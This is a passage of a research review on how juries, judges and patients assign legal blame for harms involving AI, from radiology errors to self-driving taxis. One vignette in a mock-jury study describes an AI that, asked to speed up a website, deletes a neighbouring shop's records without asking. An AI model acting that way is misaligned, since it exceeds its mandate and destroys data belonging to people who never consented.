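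Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, came close to testing the argument directly. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided which patients needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that they believed came from AI programs but that the researchers had made up. The results were wrong for 12 of the 90 X-rays. In one session, the radiologists believed that the AI's results would stay on file, and in another, that the results would be deleted.

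When the AI wrongly flagged a healthy patient, the radiologists asked for an unnecessary follow-up in 86.0% of readings if the AI's result would be kept on file and in 80.5% if it would be deleted, a statistically significant difference. Without AI, they did so for the same patients in 51.4% of readings. Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with the AI is the legally safe choice when its result is on record.

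But most of the increase, about 29 of the 35 points, occurred even when the radiologists expected the result to be deleted. The remaining difference is also fragile because it amounts to about two readings out of 40, from five radiologists who each read eight such X-rays per session.

The radiologists also followed the AI when it wrongly called a cancer patient's X-ray normal. They missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI, 26.7% when they expected the AI's result to be deleted, and 33.0% when they expected it to stay on file. The last two figures do not differ reliably. Since agreeing with a wrong "normal" offers a doctor little legal protection, most of this deference probably comes from trust in the machine.

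The experiment may still understate the effect of the fear of being sued. The radiologists knew they were taking part in research and that no patient could sue them. In a hospital, a jury could later see a record that a radiologist had overruled a correct AI.

Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten doctors and showed them a mock-up of an AI that recommends drug doses. The doctors worried that they or their colleagues would default to its answer, mainly because hospitals are rushed. They still thought using their own clinical judgment was the best way to protect their patients and themselves.

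Mansi and Riedl point out that doctors who think they will be liable for ignoring the AI may be reluctant to use their own judgment, while doctors who think they will be liable whatever they do may ignore the AI altogether. Doctors' beliefs matter more here than the law itself, because earlier research found that doctors misjudge their legal risk and that policy changes do little to correct their misjudgments. Few doctors are likely to know the results of mock-jury studies.

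Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed a larger group, 19 American doctors, about a similar tool for *It's still 100% on me*, and found that uncertainty about liability would lead them not to use its recommendations. The study shares researchers and much of its method with the smaller one, so the two are not fully independent. Psychiatrists and other doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were wary of the legal risk they would face if their assessment differed from the AI's recommendation. That worry could lead a doctor to follow the AI, or to avoid having a recommendation on file at all.

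*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on doctors' attitudes, found that most would rely on their own or a colleague's judgment if they disagreed with an AI. But the review found very few studies on malpractice or liability. What doctors expect to do may also be a poor guide to what they actually do, since the radiologists in the 2023 experiment often followed an AI that was wrong.

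Together, these findings are good evidence that wrong AI results mislead doctors, but rather weak evidence that fear of lawsuits is the reason. Doctors may also have other ways to protect themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, supports advising doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. A written reason might reassure jurors, as the second reading did, but none of these mock-jury experiments tested one.

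### What a mock jury leaves out

Like the participants in the crash experiments, these mock jurors read a short scenario and answered alone. Lawyers also had no say in who took part, although they help choose real juries.

The lack of expert witnesses is probably the most serious gap. Before reading the stroke case, participants learned that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. To apply that test, jurors need to know what radiologists ordinarily do when an AI flags a scan, which each side's expert would explain at a trial. Tobia and colleagues note that one expert would normally favour taking the AI's advice and the other would oppose it. They leave open whether jurors would tend to believe one more.

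Such testimony could matter a lot, since a single error rate reduced support for the plaintiff by 24 points in the brain-bleed case. An expert for the plaintiff might regain some of that support by explaining what the figure means. German doctors also gave their harshest ratings to the doctor who rejected standard advice, which is some reassurance that medical knowledge would not reverse the findings about drug doses.

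Group decisions could make the effect of AI larger than the individual answers suggest. In the brain-bleed case, 56.3% of participants sided with the plaintiff when the story had no AI, and 72.9% did when it included an AI flag. If we drew juries of twelve at random from people who answered this way, a majority would start out on the plaintiff's side in about 56% of juries without AI and about 92% with an AI flag. Jurors in the minority can still change the others' minds, and since nobody in these experiments discussed the case, we don't know how many of those majorities would last.

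Jury selection may matter less, because the finding doesn't seem to depend on a particular mix of people. The pattern that Tobia and colleagues found held when they adjusted for age, race and sex, and Tacconelli and colleagues' results held when they also adjusted for attitudes to AI and experience of law or medicine. But a lawyer who managed to remove every enthusiast for AI, or every sceptic, could still end up with an unusual jury.

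There are too few real cases to check the mock-jury findings against. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Juries would not normally decide those claims. Most malpractice claims in the United States settle, but Tobia and colleagues argue that their results are still useful in those cases because both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

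These stories also put only the doctor on trial. Mock jurors could decide whether to hold the doctor responsible, but if they thought the hospital had chosen a bad system or the software company had oversold it, they could not assign either a share of the fault.

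## How mock jurors divide fault when the AI cannot be a defendant

The mock jurors in the medical studies could judge only the doctor. Nguyen and colleagues gave theirs more parties to choose from, including the AI, and then told them that an AI cannot be at fault in law. Jurors therefore have to assign the AI's share of the fault to another party. If they assign it to the company behind the AI, the company pays more, and if they assign it to the victim, the victim gets less.

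The researchers recruited 199 Americans online and registered their predictions in advance. Each participant judged two of four stories. In all four, someone loses $100,000 and sues both the person who used a generative AI system and the company that developed and deployed it.

| Story | What happens | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan uses AI and ordinary software to fake an influencer's cries for help, and shares the recordings. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom. | 15.6% |
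| Weight-loss plan | An AI suggests a diet and warns people with kidney conditions to see a doctor. The user gives the plan to a friend and adds advice to fast. The friend has a kidney condition, ignores the warning and ends up in hospital. | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers. The publisher cancels the book deal. | 39.6% |
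| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website. Without asking, it deletes the records of a neighbour's shop on the same server. | 37.1% |

### Three rounds of answers

Participants first learned a simplified legal test for negligence. In the first phase, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. Before the third phase, they learned how the law converts percentages of fault into money, and a calculator showed them the result in dollars as they typed. They could see their previous answers each time, so forgetting probably explains few of the changes in their answers.

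Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. They did so mostly in the manuscript and data stories, where the AI had helped cause the damage. One participant gave it 65% of the fault for deleting business data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35%, but noted that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

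The share of fault that participants assigned to the AI was at best weakly related to how much of a mind they saw in AI. It had a correlation of 0.12 with ratings of AI's ability to plan and control itself, and 0.11 with ratings of its ability to feel pain and pleasure. However, participants were rating the AI systems they use themselves, and someone who sees no self-control in a chatbot may think differently about a program that decides to clear a server.

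### Where the AI's share went

In the first phase, three participants divided fault for the manuscript story identically, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Each then handled the AI's 15% differently.

One participant gave all of the AI's 15 points to the deployer, which made the split 10, 55 and 35. Another kept the other shares in proportion. Those shares were 10, 40 and 35, which add up to 85, so dividing each by 0.85 gives 11.8, 47.1 and 41.2. This participant entered 12, 47 and 41. The last participant entered 25, 30 and 45, cutting the deployer's share from 40 to 30 even though there were 15 more points to hand out.

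Nguyen and colleagues use the term *blame leakage* for any part of the AI's share of fault that goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. It resembles the moral crumple zone, except that the victim can absorb blame too. They measured leakage against two baselines, ignoring very small changes. The first baseline gives the AI's whole share to the deployer. Blame leaked by this measure in 71 of the 97 records (one person's answers to one story) in which the person had assigned the AI some fault. It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. The second baseline scales up the other parties' shares in proportion, and blame leaked by this measure in only 26 of 95 records. This count excludes two records in which the person had assigned the AI all the fault, because there were no other shares to scale.

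The figure of 71 overstates how often people changed their minds about the victim or the user. It includes the participant who entered 12, 47 and 41, who still blamed the three parties in the same proportions. Percentages must add up to 100, so when one party is removed, the others' shares have to grow. They grow in proportion unless the juror decides that a particular party should take the blame for the missing one.

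There are good arguments that the deployer should take on the AI's share of the fault. The law already adds an employee's share of the fault to the employer's, and it would be odd if a company could avoid this by replacing the employee with software. But nobody told participants to treat the AI as an employee. In the kidnapping and weight-loss stories, the researchers also wrote the facts so that the company did not contribute to the harm. About 25 of the 97 records came from these two stories, and participants who reasonably assigned the company no fault in them would be counted as leaking blame.

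American courts also usually scale up the remaining shares when a defendant cannot pay. In one California case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the remaining defendants' shares rose from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. The smaller count is better evidence that removing the AI changes how people judge the other parties, but the larger count is still useful for estimating how much money victims might lose compared with a rule that makes deployers liable for their AI.

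Even 26 of 95 may be too high, because some people revise their answers whenever they get a second chance, and the study had no group that answered twice with the AI still on the list. The 292 records that gave the AI no fault could serve as a rough check, since any changes in them between the first two phases can't have come from redistributing the AI's share.

The study also had no comparison condition in which a human employee of the company deleted the neighbour's records and participants then learned that they could not assign the employee any fault. If participants moved the employee's share to the victim and the user as often as they moved the AI's, the shift would be a general effect of missing defendants and not specific to AI.

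### What a few points are worth

A small change in the percentages of fault can greatly change what the victim gets, depending on two kinds of legal rule. One concerns defendants who cannot pay. Under *proportionate liability*, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) cites a Florida case in which Walt Disney World was 1% at fault and had to pay for 86% of the harm. Some states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to defendants above a threshold, such as 51% of the fault.

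Suppose the user in the manuscript story has no money, so the author can collect only from the AI company. The table shows what the author would collect from the company under each of the three participants' second answers.

| | Deployer absorbs the AI's share | Other shares scaled up | Blame moves to victim and user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault of victim, deployer and user | 10, 55, 35 | 12, 47, 41 | 25, 30, 45 |
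| Proportionate liability | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability from 51% | $90,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |

Assigning the deployer 47% of the fault instead of 55% costs the author $43,000 under the 51% threshold, but only $2,000 under full joint and several liability.

The other kind of rule applies when the victim is partly at fault. Under *contributory negligence*, which four states and the District of Columbia still used in 2012, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. The author would lose all $100,000 in every column of the table. Under a 50% bar, a victim who is 49% at fault gets $51,000, but one who is 50% at fault gets nothing.

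### Do jurors adjust the numbers?

A juror who knows these rules might change the percentages to get the victim paid. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in the third phase by teaching about two-thirds of the participants a rule with a threshold and the rest only rules without one. After learning about a threshold, participants crossed it in only 10 of 258 records, nine times in the victim's favour. Participants in the comparison group crossed a threshold they had not heard of in 3 of 131 records.

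The difference between 3.9% and 2.3% could easily be due to chance. None of the four rules had a detectable effect on its own. In an analysis that combined them and adjusted for earlier answers, learning about a threshold moved the final result to the victim's side about 4 percentage points more often (plausible range 0.3 to 7.6).

The few who crossed a threshold did not mention the rule or the money in their explanations. One raised the deployer's share of the fault for the leaked manuscript from 10% to 51%, assuming that the company had led the user to think the file would be safe, though the story contains no such assurance. Another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave much the same explanation as before.

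Real verdicts suggest that juries do this more often. Best and Donohue compared 823 jury findings from 2001 and 2005 in ordinary negligence cases. Some came from states where victims can recover some damages unless they are entirely at fault, and the others came from states where a victim who is more than 50% at fault gets nothing. Nearly all juries in the second group probably knew about the threshold, since most of those states require or allow judges to explain it.

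| Victim's share of the fault | Verdicts in states without a threshold | Verdicts in states with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% |

Juries put more than half the fault on the victim in 21.9% of cases without a threshold and 7.6% with one. When Best and Donohue controlled for the type of case, the parties and the state's population, the gap grew to 21.5 points.

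Part of the gap probably arises before trial, because a victim who expects to get most of the blame has little reason to sue in a state where that means getting nothing. But if those cases disappeared, every other category's share would grow in proportion. Verdicts of 40–49% would rise from 12.1% to about 14%, and verdicts of exactly 50% from 16.0% to about 19%. The actual figures are 19.5% and 20.9%, so missing cases could explain most of the increase at exactly 50% but much less of the increase at 40–49%. Best and Donohue add that victims can't predict their share precisely, so the threshold should also discourage some cases that would have ended a little below 50%. They conclude that juries lower some victims' share of the blame enough to keep them under the threshold.

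Nguyen and colleagues' closest test was the 50% bar, which raised the proportion of answers on the victim's side by an estimated 4.7 points and probably by no more than 12.5. Their participants had less opportunity to adjust the numbers than a real jury, because they learned the rule after writing down their percentages and could see those percentages when they answered again. Real jurors can learn the rule before they choose any number, and they have usually seen the injured person in court. Also, only 137 of the 258 records were in the range where the researchers thought a juror might be tempted to cross the bar. In an earlier mock-jury experiment, Leibman, Bennett and Fetter told some jurors about a threshold and not others, and found only weak evidence that knowing about it lowered the victim's share of the fault.

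If juries do reduce victims' share of fault to keep them under the threshold, the threshold may not save defendants much money. Best and Donohue calculated that if every claim were worth $100, victims would get an average of $63.69 in states with a threshold and $60.81 in states without one. Missing cases could also produce this result, because the victims who stay out of court would have brought the average down.

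### A proposal to make negligent deployers pay

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that legislators apply joint and several liability to companies and people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The rule would cover unintentional harms that a court can't divide into separate parts. They argue that blame often shifts to the user, who usually has less money than the deployer, and that jurors are unlikely to assign fault to a company only because it can pay. Nevada and Oregon provide precedents, since both generally use proportionate liability in negligence cases but make exceptions for harm from hazardous substances.

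They accept that the rule could be costly for small AI companies and slow innovation, but think stronger incentives to prevent harm and buy insurance would be worth it. The rule would not help when the victim alone has absorbed the AI's share, as happened in 23 of the 97 records. It could also make a user with money, such as a hospital, pay for the failings of a bankrupt AI company.

The proposal also does much more than correct the leakage. In the scaled-up example, only about 6 of the user's 41 points come from the AI's share, but a deployer that paid for everything would cover all 41, most of which reflect the user's own carelessness. Under a more targeted rule, jurors would assign the AI a share on the verdict form, even though it is not a defendant, and that share would be added to the deployer's. A Pennsylvania court did something similar when it added an employee's 19% share of fault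 to the employer's 45%. The combined 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

The evidence that jurors would not invent fault is also limited. After learning about full joint and several liability, participants raised a blameless deployer's share of fault above zero in only 2 of 68 records. But the rule's effect could plausibly be as large as 7.5 points, which would matter to a company facing thousands of claims.

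The participants were also unusual jurors. Unlike most American adults, all had at least a bachelor's degree. Another 94 people gave up before finishing, many of them perhaps put off by the compulsory test of arithmetic and reading. The participants read short statements that settled most questions about who could and should have prevented the harm. At a trial, the lawyers would spend much of their time arguing about those questions.

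### Developers, deployers and the people who use AI

The leakage is a little surprising, because people seem willing to make developers pay when asked directly. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues (2023) asked 572 people how much users and developers should pay in damages in 37 stories from a book by Hidalgo and colleagues. Participants thought developers should pay more than users. The amounts varied a great deal between stories, and depended partly on how morally wrong the machine's action seemed and whether there was a victim. A handbook chapter, *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* (2025), reports that people expected developers to pay the largest share in most cases, though it may well describe the same data.

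These results are compatible with those of Nguyen and colleagues. Lima and colleagues asked only what users and developers should pay, so their participants couldn't assign part of the loss to the victim. A juror can also think the AI company should pay more than the user and still give the user some of the AI's share.

Another way to prevent leakage would be to let the AI be a defendant. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) examined this idea in a survey of 3,315 Americans. The handbook chapter concludes that making AI systems legal persons may conflict with the policies people prefer. Victims would also gain little, because they could collect nothing from an AI unless someone gave it assets or insurance.

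Nguyen and colleagues treated the developer and the deployer as a single company, partly because two companies can agree in a contract which of them will pay. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* restricts such agreements in lawsuits over unlawful discrimination in decisions that an automated system materially influenced, for example in hiring, lending or housing. The bill covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 and requires the court to assign developers and deployers their relative shares of the fault.

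Suppose an employer uses a screening tool that unlawfully rejects an older applicant, who loses $100,000. If the developer is 60% at fault and the employer 40%, they would normally owe $60,000 and $40,000. The act does not extend joint and several liability beyond existing law, so if the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may get only $40,000. The act also doesn't allow the court to assign part of the liability to the applicant unless existing law already does.

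The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, advertised or agreed to. This gives developers a reason to describe the permitted uses narrowly. But if the employer used the tool as intended, the act voids any contract clause that makes the employer pay for the developer's own failings, though either company can still buy insurance.

Under this rule, jurors who blame the screening tool itself would have to assign its share of the fault to the developer or the employer. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which they would choose, because one company was both developer and employer in the study.

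## Experiments with sitting judges

Nguyen and colleagues had to teach their mock jurors how percentages of fault determine damages. Trial judges already know this, and in a bench trial they set the percentages themselves. They should also be better than most people at keeping their feelings about a defendant out of the decision. To test whether they are, Rachlinski and Wistrich, a law professor at Cornell and a retired federal magistrate judge, gave the Yellow Cab stories to 967 judges, nearly all of them American trial judges.

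Rachlinski and Wistrich recruited judges at training conferences, which largely avoided the risk that volunteers for a study of driverless cars might have unusually strong views about them. They gave talks with titles that didn't mention cars, such as "Inside the Judicial Mind", and handed out a short questionnaire before each talk. Judges in Minnesota and Texas had to attend the conference, and the talk was for all attendees at every conference except the federal one. Rachlinski and Wistrich are confident that over 90% of the judges in the room responded, and only one judge asked them not to use the answers.

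The sample included many judges with little experience of injury cases. It included 361 newly elected Texas judges, and in the second study about a third of the judges worked in family, juvenile or probate courts.

### Dividing the fault

In the first study, 531 judges from Minnesota, Texas and Ohio divided the fault between Yellow Cab and the jaywalking woman. They assigned the company an average of 52% of the fault when the taxi drove itself and 43% when it had a driver.

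The nine-point difference can determine whether the woman is paid at all, because in all three states she gets nothing if she is more at fault than the company. If she lost $20,000, she would get $10,000 from a judge who put 50% of the fault on Yellow Cab, but nothing from one who put 49% on it. When the taxi drove itself, 67% of the judges put at least half the fault on Yellow Cab and so would have awarded her something, compared with 51% when it had a driver.

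The outcome of this case is unusually sensitive to the nine-point difference because the two averages fall on either side of the threshold. If the woman had been in a crosswalk, most judges would probably have put well over half the fault on the company in both versions. The difference would then have changed how much she got, but rarely whether she got anything.

The judges read a reminder of the threshold in the questionnaire before they answered, so some may have chosen 50% to make sure she was paid. Nguyen and colleagues found little sign that mock jurors adjusted their answers this way, but those jurors wrote down their percentages before they learned the rule. Every judge saw the reminder, so we can't tell whether it affected their answers.

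Missing answers can't explain the result. Ten of the 217 judges given the driverless version gave no usable answer, compared with three of the 314 given the version with a human driver. Even if all ten had put no fault on the taxi, its average share of the fault would have fallen only to about 50%.

### Brad, Bonnie and DeShawn

In Minnesota and Texas, Rachlinski and Wistrich named the human driver Brad to suggest a white man, Bonnie to suggest a white woman, or DeShawn to suggest a Black man.

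| Who was driving | Judges | Average fault put on Yellow Cab | Judges who put at least half the fault on Yellow Cab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (self-driving) | 161 | 52% | 67% |
| Bonnie | 86 | 47% | 60% |
| DeShawn | 98 | 43% | 49% |
| Brad | 88 | 39% | 43% |

The gap between machine and human was 13 points when the human was Brad and only 5 when it was Bonnie. The self-driving taxi differed reliably from Brad and DeShawn but not from Bonnie. Whether an experiment finds a large asymmetry or none may therefore depend on which human it compares with the machine.

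With only 86 judges in that group, the true gap could plausibly be anything from zero to about 11 points. That range is too wide to conclude that the judges treated Bonnie like a machine.

Rachlinski and Wistrich think the result reflects sexist stereotypes about women drivers. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The average fault shares for the three named drivers did not differ reliably, and the only reliable difference among them was that more judges reached the 50% threshold for Bonnie than for Brad. The table is still a useful warning about experiments that compare a machine with "a human driver", because the results may depend on which driver people imagine.

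### Putting a price on pain

The second study removed the question of fault, so the 436 judges only had to decide how much to award the injured programmer for pain and suffering. Two years after the accident, pain still made it hard for the programmer to help the children with homework or play sports with them. The doctors expected the symptoms to last but had found no specific physical injury that explained them. Yellow Cab argued that the injuries weren't serious.

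More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure, and many of them wrote that they needed more information. The share who gave no figure was similar in the two versions (20% with the self-driving taxi and 24% with the driver), so missing answers probably didn't create the difference between the versions. But the results describe only judges who were willing to name a sum after reading about a page of facts.

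| | Self-driving taxi | Taxi with a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who gave an answer | 172 | 167 |
| Average award | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 9 | 21 |
| Judges who awarded $1 million or more | 23 | 15 |

The average award was $74,000 higher when a machine caused the injury, but the averages are a poor guide to what a typical judge did because a few very large awards can raise them substantially. In a group of 172 judges, a single $5 million award adds about $29,000 to the average, so three could produce the whole gap. The averages were also unstable. In an earlier summary covering 933 judges, Rachlinski and Wistrich reported averages of $340,000 and $243,000, a gap of $97,000. Adding 34 more judges reduced that gap by almost a quarter.

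The median award, the middle one when all the awards are ranked by size, was the same in both versions. A few huge awards don't affect the median, but two sets of awards can have the same median even if their highest and lowest awards differ.

Rachlinski and Wistrich therefore ran a regression on the fourth root of each award, measured in thousands of dollars. On this scale, $100,000 becomes about 3.2 and $1 million about 5.6, so the largest awards no longer dominate. They used a Tobit regression, which allows for many awards at the lowest possible value, here zero. The difference between the self-driving taxi and the taxi with a driver was statistically significant (p = .007). The fourth-root averages were 3.28 and 3.00, equivalent to awards of about $116,000 and $81,000.

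The difference does not depend only on a few enormous awards, and most of it seems to come from the judges who awarded nothing. If the published averages include those judges, excluding them leaves averages of 3.46 and 3.43, both equivalent to about $140,000. On this scale, the judges who awarded anything gave almost the same in both versions. The number of million-dollar awards also did not differ reliably.

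This suggests a narrower finding than the averages do. When a machine had caused the injury, fewer judges awarded the programmer nothing, but the judges did not clearly increase every award. Some may have accepted Yellow Cab's argument that the injuries weren't serious, perhaps more readily when a person had been driving.

Even the regression result may be less certain than it looks. Judges from the same place tend to give similar awards, with medians ranging from $50,000 in Ohio to $250,000 among New York's family court judges. Rachlinski and Wistrich adjusted for this, but the usual adjustment tends to overstate certainty when there are few groups.

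The type of driver also mattered more to Republican judges than to Democratic ones. The median Republican award was $100,000 against the self-driving taxi and $55,000 against the taxi with a driver, while the median Democratic award was $100,000 against both. Only 86 judges in this analysis were Republicans, though, and politics made no detectable difference in the study of fault. The type of driver seemed to matter less to the awards of more experienced judges, but that result was borderline (p = .06).

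### Which explanations survive

The judges can't have been targeting a richer defendant, because Yellow Cab owned both taxis.

A stricter standard for companies is harder to rule out. The defendant was legally the same in both versions, but one version included a driver, often named, with whom the judge could sympathise, while the driverless version had only the company. Some of the asymmetry could therefore be leniency towards a worker who was briefly dazzled. A third version in which an ordinary taxi's brakes fail would help to test this, because neither a computer nor a driver would have made the mistake. If judges were as hard on Yellow Cab for the brakes as for the sensors, hostility to self-driving cars would be a less convincing explanation.

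Judges may also have expected more of the self-driving taxi, although they had read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates. Taxis with similar overall rates can still differ in how well they should cope with glare. A flash of light can blind a person, but a judge could reasonably think that a company replacing eyes with sensors should choose sensors that work in glare. Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that assigning more fault to the self-driving taxi "might be reasonable".

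None of this should affect the award for pain and suffering, since Yellow Cab had already accepted full liability. Rachlinski and Wistrich think the higher awards probably come from "an intuitive animosity towards a new technology". They infer this mostly by ruling out other explanations, because they never asked the judges how they felt about self-driving cars or why they chose a particular sum.

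They raise an alternative explanation, that judges used the award to punish Yellow Cab, which has not been ruled out. An experiment could test this by giving judges a separate line for punitive damages. If the difference in pain-and-suffering awards then disappeared, the judges had probably been punishing the company. If it remained, animosity would be a better explanation.

Rachlinski and Wistrich also predict that judges will make legal rules that are harder on self-driving cars. Their experiments are weak evidence for this. No judge had to decide a question of law, such as whether a company should be liable without fault. Only 11 of the 967 judges sat on appeal courts, which do much to shape such rules. A judge who is slightly harsh in one case about glare might still be careful when writing a rule for thousands of cases.

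### Are judges different from other people?

Rachlinski and Wistrich didn't give their stories to lay people, so we have to compare judges with lay people across studies. The overall pattern is similar for both groups. Lay participants usually blame a machine somewhat more than a person for a crash, and those in Liu and Du's experiments also wanted more compensation for the victim when a machine caused the crash.

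The gap in the judges' fault shares was, if anything, larger than the gap among lay people. Relative to how much individual answers varied, the judges' gap was about 0.37 (Cohen's *d*), compared with 0.16 when Stojilović and colleagues asked lay people to blame a self-driving car or a taxi driver. If we picked one judge at random from each version, the judge with the self-driving taxi would have given the higher fault share about 60% of the time.

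But the judges may not be harsher than lay people. Stojilović and colleagues' participants rated the car and its company separately, and the gap was far larger for the companies (*d* of 1.05) than for the cars. The judges decided how much fault to give a company for what its car or driver had done, and their gap falls between the lay participants' gaps for cars and for companies. The judges also had to divide 100% of the fault between the company and a careless pedestrian, which lay participants in that study did not.

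The type of accident may matter as much as who is judging it. In the one story where Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed the human driver more, there was a clue that someone might step into the road. The flash of light in Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiment came without warning, and they acknowledge that their results might not hold if the driver or car could have anticipated the danger.

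Judges can sound much friendlier to self-driving cars when discussing them in general. Copp and Kemmelmeier (2021), in *Next Stop*, describe three focus groups held in 2019 with about 30 judges who were taking courses at the National Judicial College in Reno. Nearly all of them expected self-driving cars to reduce traffic deaths substantially, and some said they were old enough to benefit greatly from one themselves. They were cautious about liability. Some thought the manufacturer alone should be liable for a fully autonomous car, but wondered whether this should still hold if the owner had failed to update the software. They also worried that new laws might target wealthy carmakers when a smaller supplier was more to blame.

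These judges were volunteers talking in front of colleagues, so they may have been more enthusiastic than most judges. But people who are optimistic about the technology can still judge it harshly after a crash. A judge who expects self-driving cars to save thousands of lives may be especially disappointed by one that drives straight into a pedestrian. The more trusting lay people in Franklin and colleagues' second study seem to have been disappointed in this way.

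A real trial gives judges more chances to correct a first impression. They hear both sides at length, and in a bench trial they normally have to explain their decision. Rachlinski and Wistrich recommend written opinions because a judge who has to explain why a machine deserves harsher treatment might find no good reason. That seems sensible, but in their earlier test, giving an explanation did not make judges rely less on misleading intuitions.

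More evidence about safety may also help a company less than it hopes. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite work by Kip Viscusi suggesting that defendants may struggle to convince judges that taking cost-effective precautions should clear them of liability.

### Later studies and other countries

There seem to be no later experiments in which judges or practising lawyers decide who is to blame for harm caused by a machine. Almost everything we know about how judges assign such blame comes from two short scenarios about the same taxi company.

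The data are also getting old. The Texas judges answered between 2017 and 2021, when few of them could have seen a driverless taxi. Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that the effects might fade as the technology becomes familiar. Judges have since become more familiar with some kinds of AI. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a late 2025 survey in which more than 60% of the federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that only 112 of the 502 judges contacted responded, and fewer than one in four used such tools every day or week. Using AI for legal work also doesn't necessarily change how judges assess blame when a driverless car hits someone.

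There is even less evidence from outside the United States, although judges there usually decide injury claims without a jury. The Yellow Cab studies included only 33 foreign judges, all Canadian. Their median award was $55,000, but the group was far too small to show whether they treat machines differently. For *Cui bono?*, Dhungel and Heine interviewed 20 judges in Germany about using AI to help decide cases, and noted that studies directly involving judges are rare. The interviews provide little evidence of how these judges would treat someone injured by AI.

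The closest foreign counterpart is a registered experiment with 6,200 lay people in South Korea, *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho and colleagues, 2026). In it, 4,200 participants acted as mock judges in traffic cases, dividing fault and setting awards for pain and suffering, as the American judges did. The other 2,000 judged the same accidents in everyday language. Comparing the two groups should show whether legal terms and instructions change the answers.

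The Korean study could also help answer the question about ability that the Yellow Cab stories left open. Its self-driving cars vary in whether they are better than people at predicting and avoiding accidents or only as good, and in whether they have an infrared camera that could help prevent a crash at night. If people blame a self-driving car more only when it had the better equipment or skills, expectations are probably the reason. If they blame it more even when it was no better than a human driver, dislike of the technology becomes more plausible. The experiment ended in March 2026, but its registration gives no results.

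## Surveys of who would sue over a machine's decision

The judges and mock jurors in the experiments so far all decided cases that someone had already brought. Most injured people never sue, and only a small percentage of American car crashes lead to a lawsuit. If people are more willing to sue over a machine's error than over a person's, the company that runs the machine will pay more even if every judge and juror treats the two errors alike.

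### Suing a driverless car

One proposal is to judge self-driving cars' errors under negligence, the standard courts already apply to human drivers. A court would ask whether the car drove reasonably, without having to examine its algorithm.

A survey experiment published in an American law review tested whether applying the negligence rule to both human drivers and autonomous vehicles would lead to the same liability. Victims were significantly more likely to sue when the driver was an autonomous vehicle. The article attributes this to algorithm aversion and concludes that a neutral rule can still lead to greater liability for machines.

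Suppose human drivers injure 1,000 people and driverless cars injure another 1,000 in identical accidents. If 200 people in the first group sue and 300 in the second, and courts find negligence in half of each set of cases, 100 suits over human drivers succeed and 150 over driverless cars. Driverless cars then carry more liability even though judges and jurors treated both kinds of case alike. That extra liability makes a driverless car more expensive to own, which could put people off buying one even if it is safer.

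A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be small. It may also have causes other than aversion to machines. A victim may assume that a driverless car has a rich company behind it, or expect jurors to be harsher on a machine. If the victim expects harsher jurors, readiness to sue is partly a prediction about the verdict. Many people with good claims against human drivers never sue, so a higher rate of suits against machines could be closer to the right one.

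Newstalk 870's *Would You Sue a Driverless Car After Accident?* describes a survey of some 1,500 Americans with a similar result. 33% thought they would sue over a crash with a level 0 car, and the share rose sharply with the level of automation. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a radio station's summary of a survey that a legal firm helped to run. If the same people answered for all six levels, they may also have felt that their answers ought to change with the level.

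The public appears much less keen on lawsuits in response to other questions. In the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform's *Torts of the Future Survey 2017* (2017), 82% of respondents disagreed that lawsuits and lawyers were the best way to regulate technologies such as driverless cars. The institute belongs to a business lobby and wrote the question. But even a neutral version would have been about policy, and someone who dislikes lawsuits in general may still sue when faced with a hospital bill.

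### A rejected applicant and a denied claim

In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied decisions that cost people money rather than injure them. They recruited 5,000 people to match the US population on age, sex, race, income and region. Everyone read two stories, and for each one a separate random draw determined whether an algorithm or human staff made the decision.

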